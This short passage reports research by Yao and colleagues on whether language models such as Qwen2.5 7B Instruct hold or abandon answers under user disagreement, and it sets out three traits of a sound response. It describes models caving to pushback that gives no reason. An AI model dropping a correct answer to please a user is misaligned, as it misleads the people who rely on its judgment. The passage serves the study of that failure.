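Models also resist social pressure in some cases. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, usually gave up its least firmly held answers when the user proposed another, but kept about three quarters of its firmest ones, more than its base version did. According to Yao and colleagues, a model that responds well to disagreement would keep a firmly held answer when a user objects without giving a reason, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and yield more readily when it is unsure.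 None of the 13 versions they tested did all three, but each was done by at least one version, and they see no evident reason why one training recipe could not produce all three.
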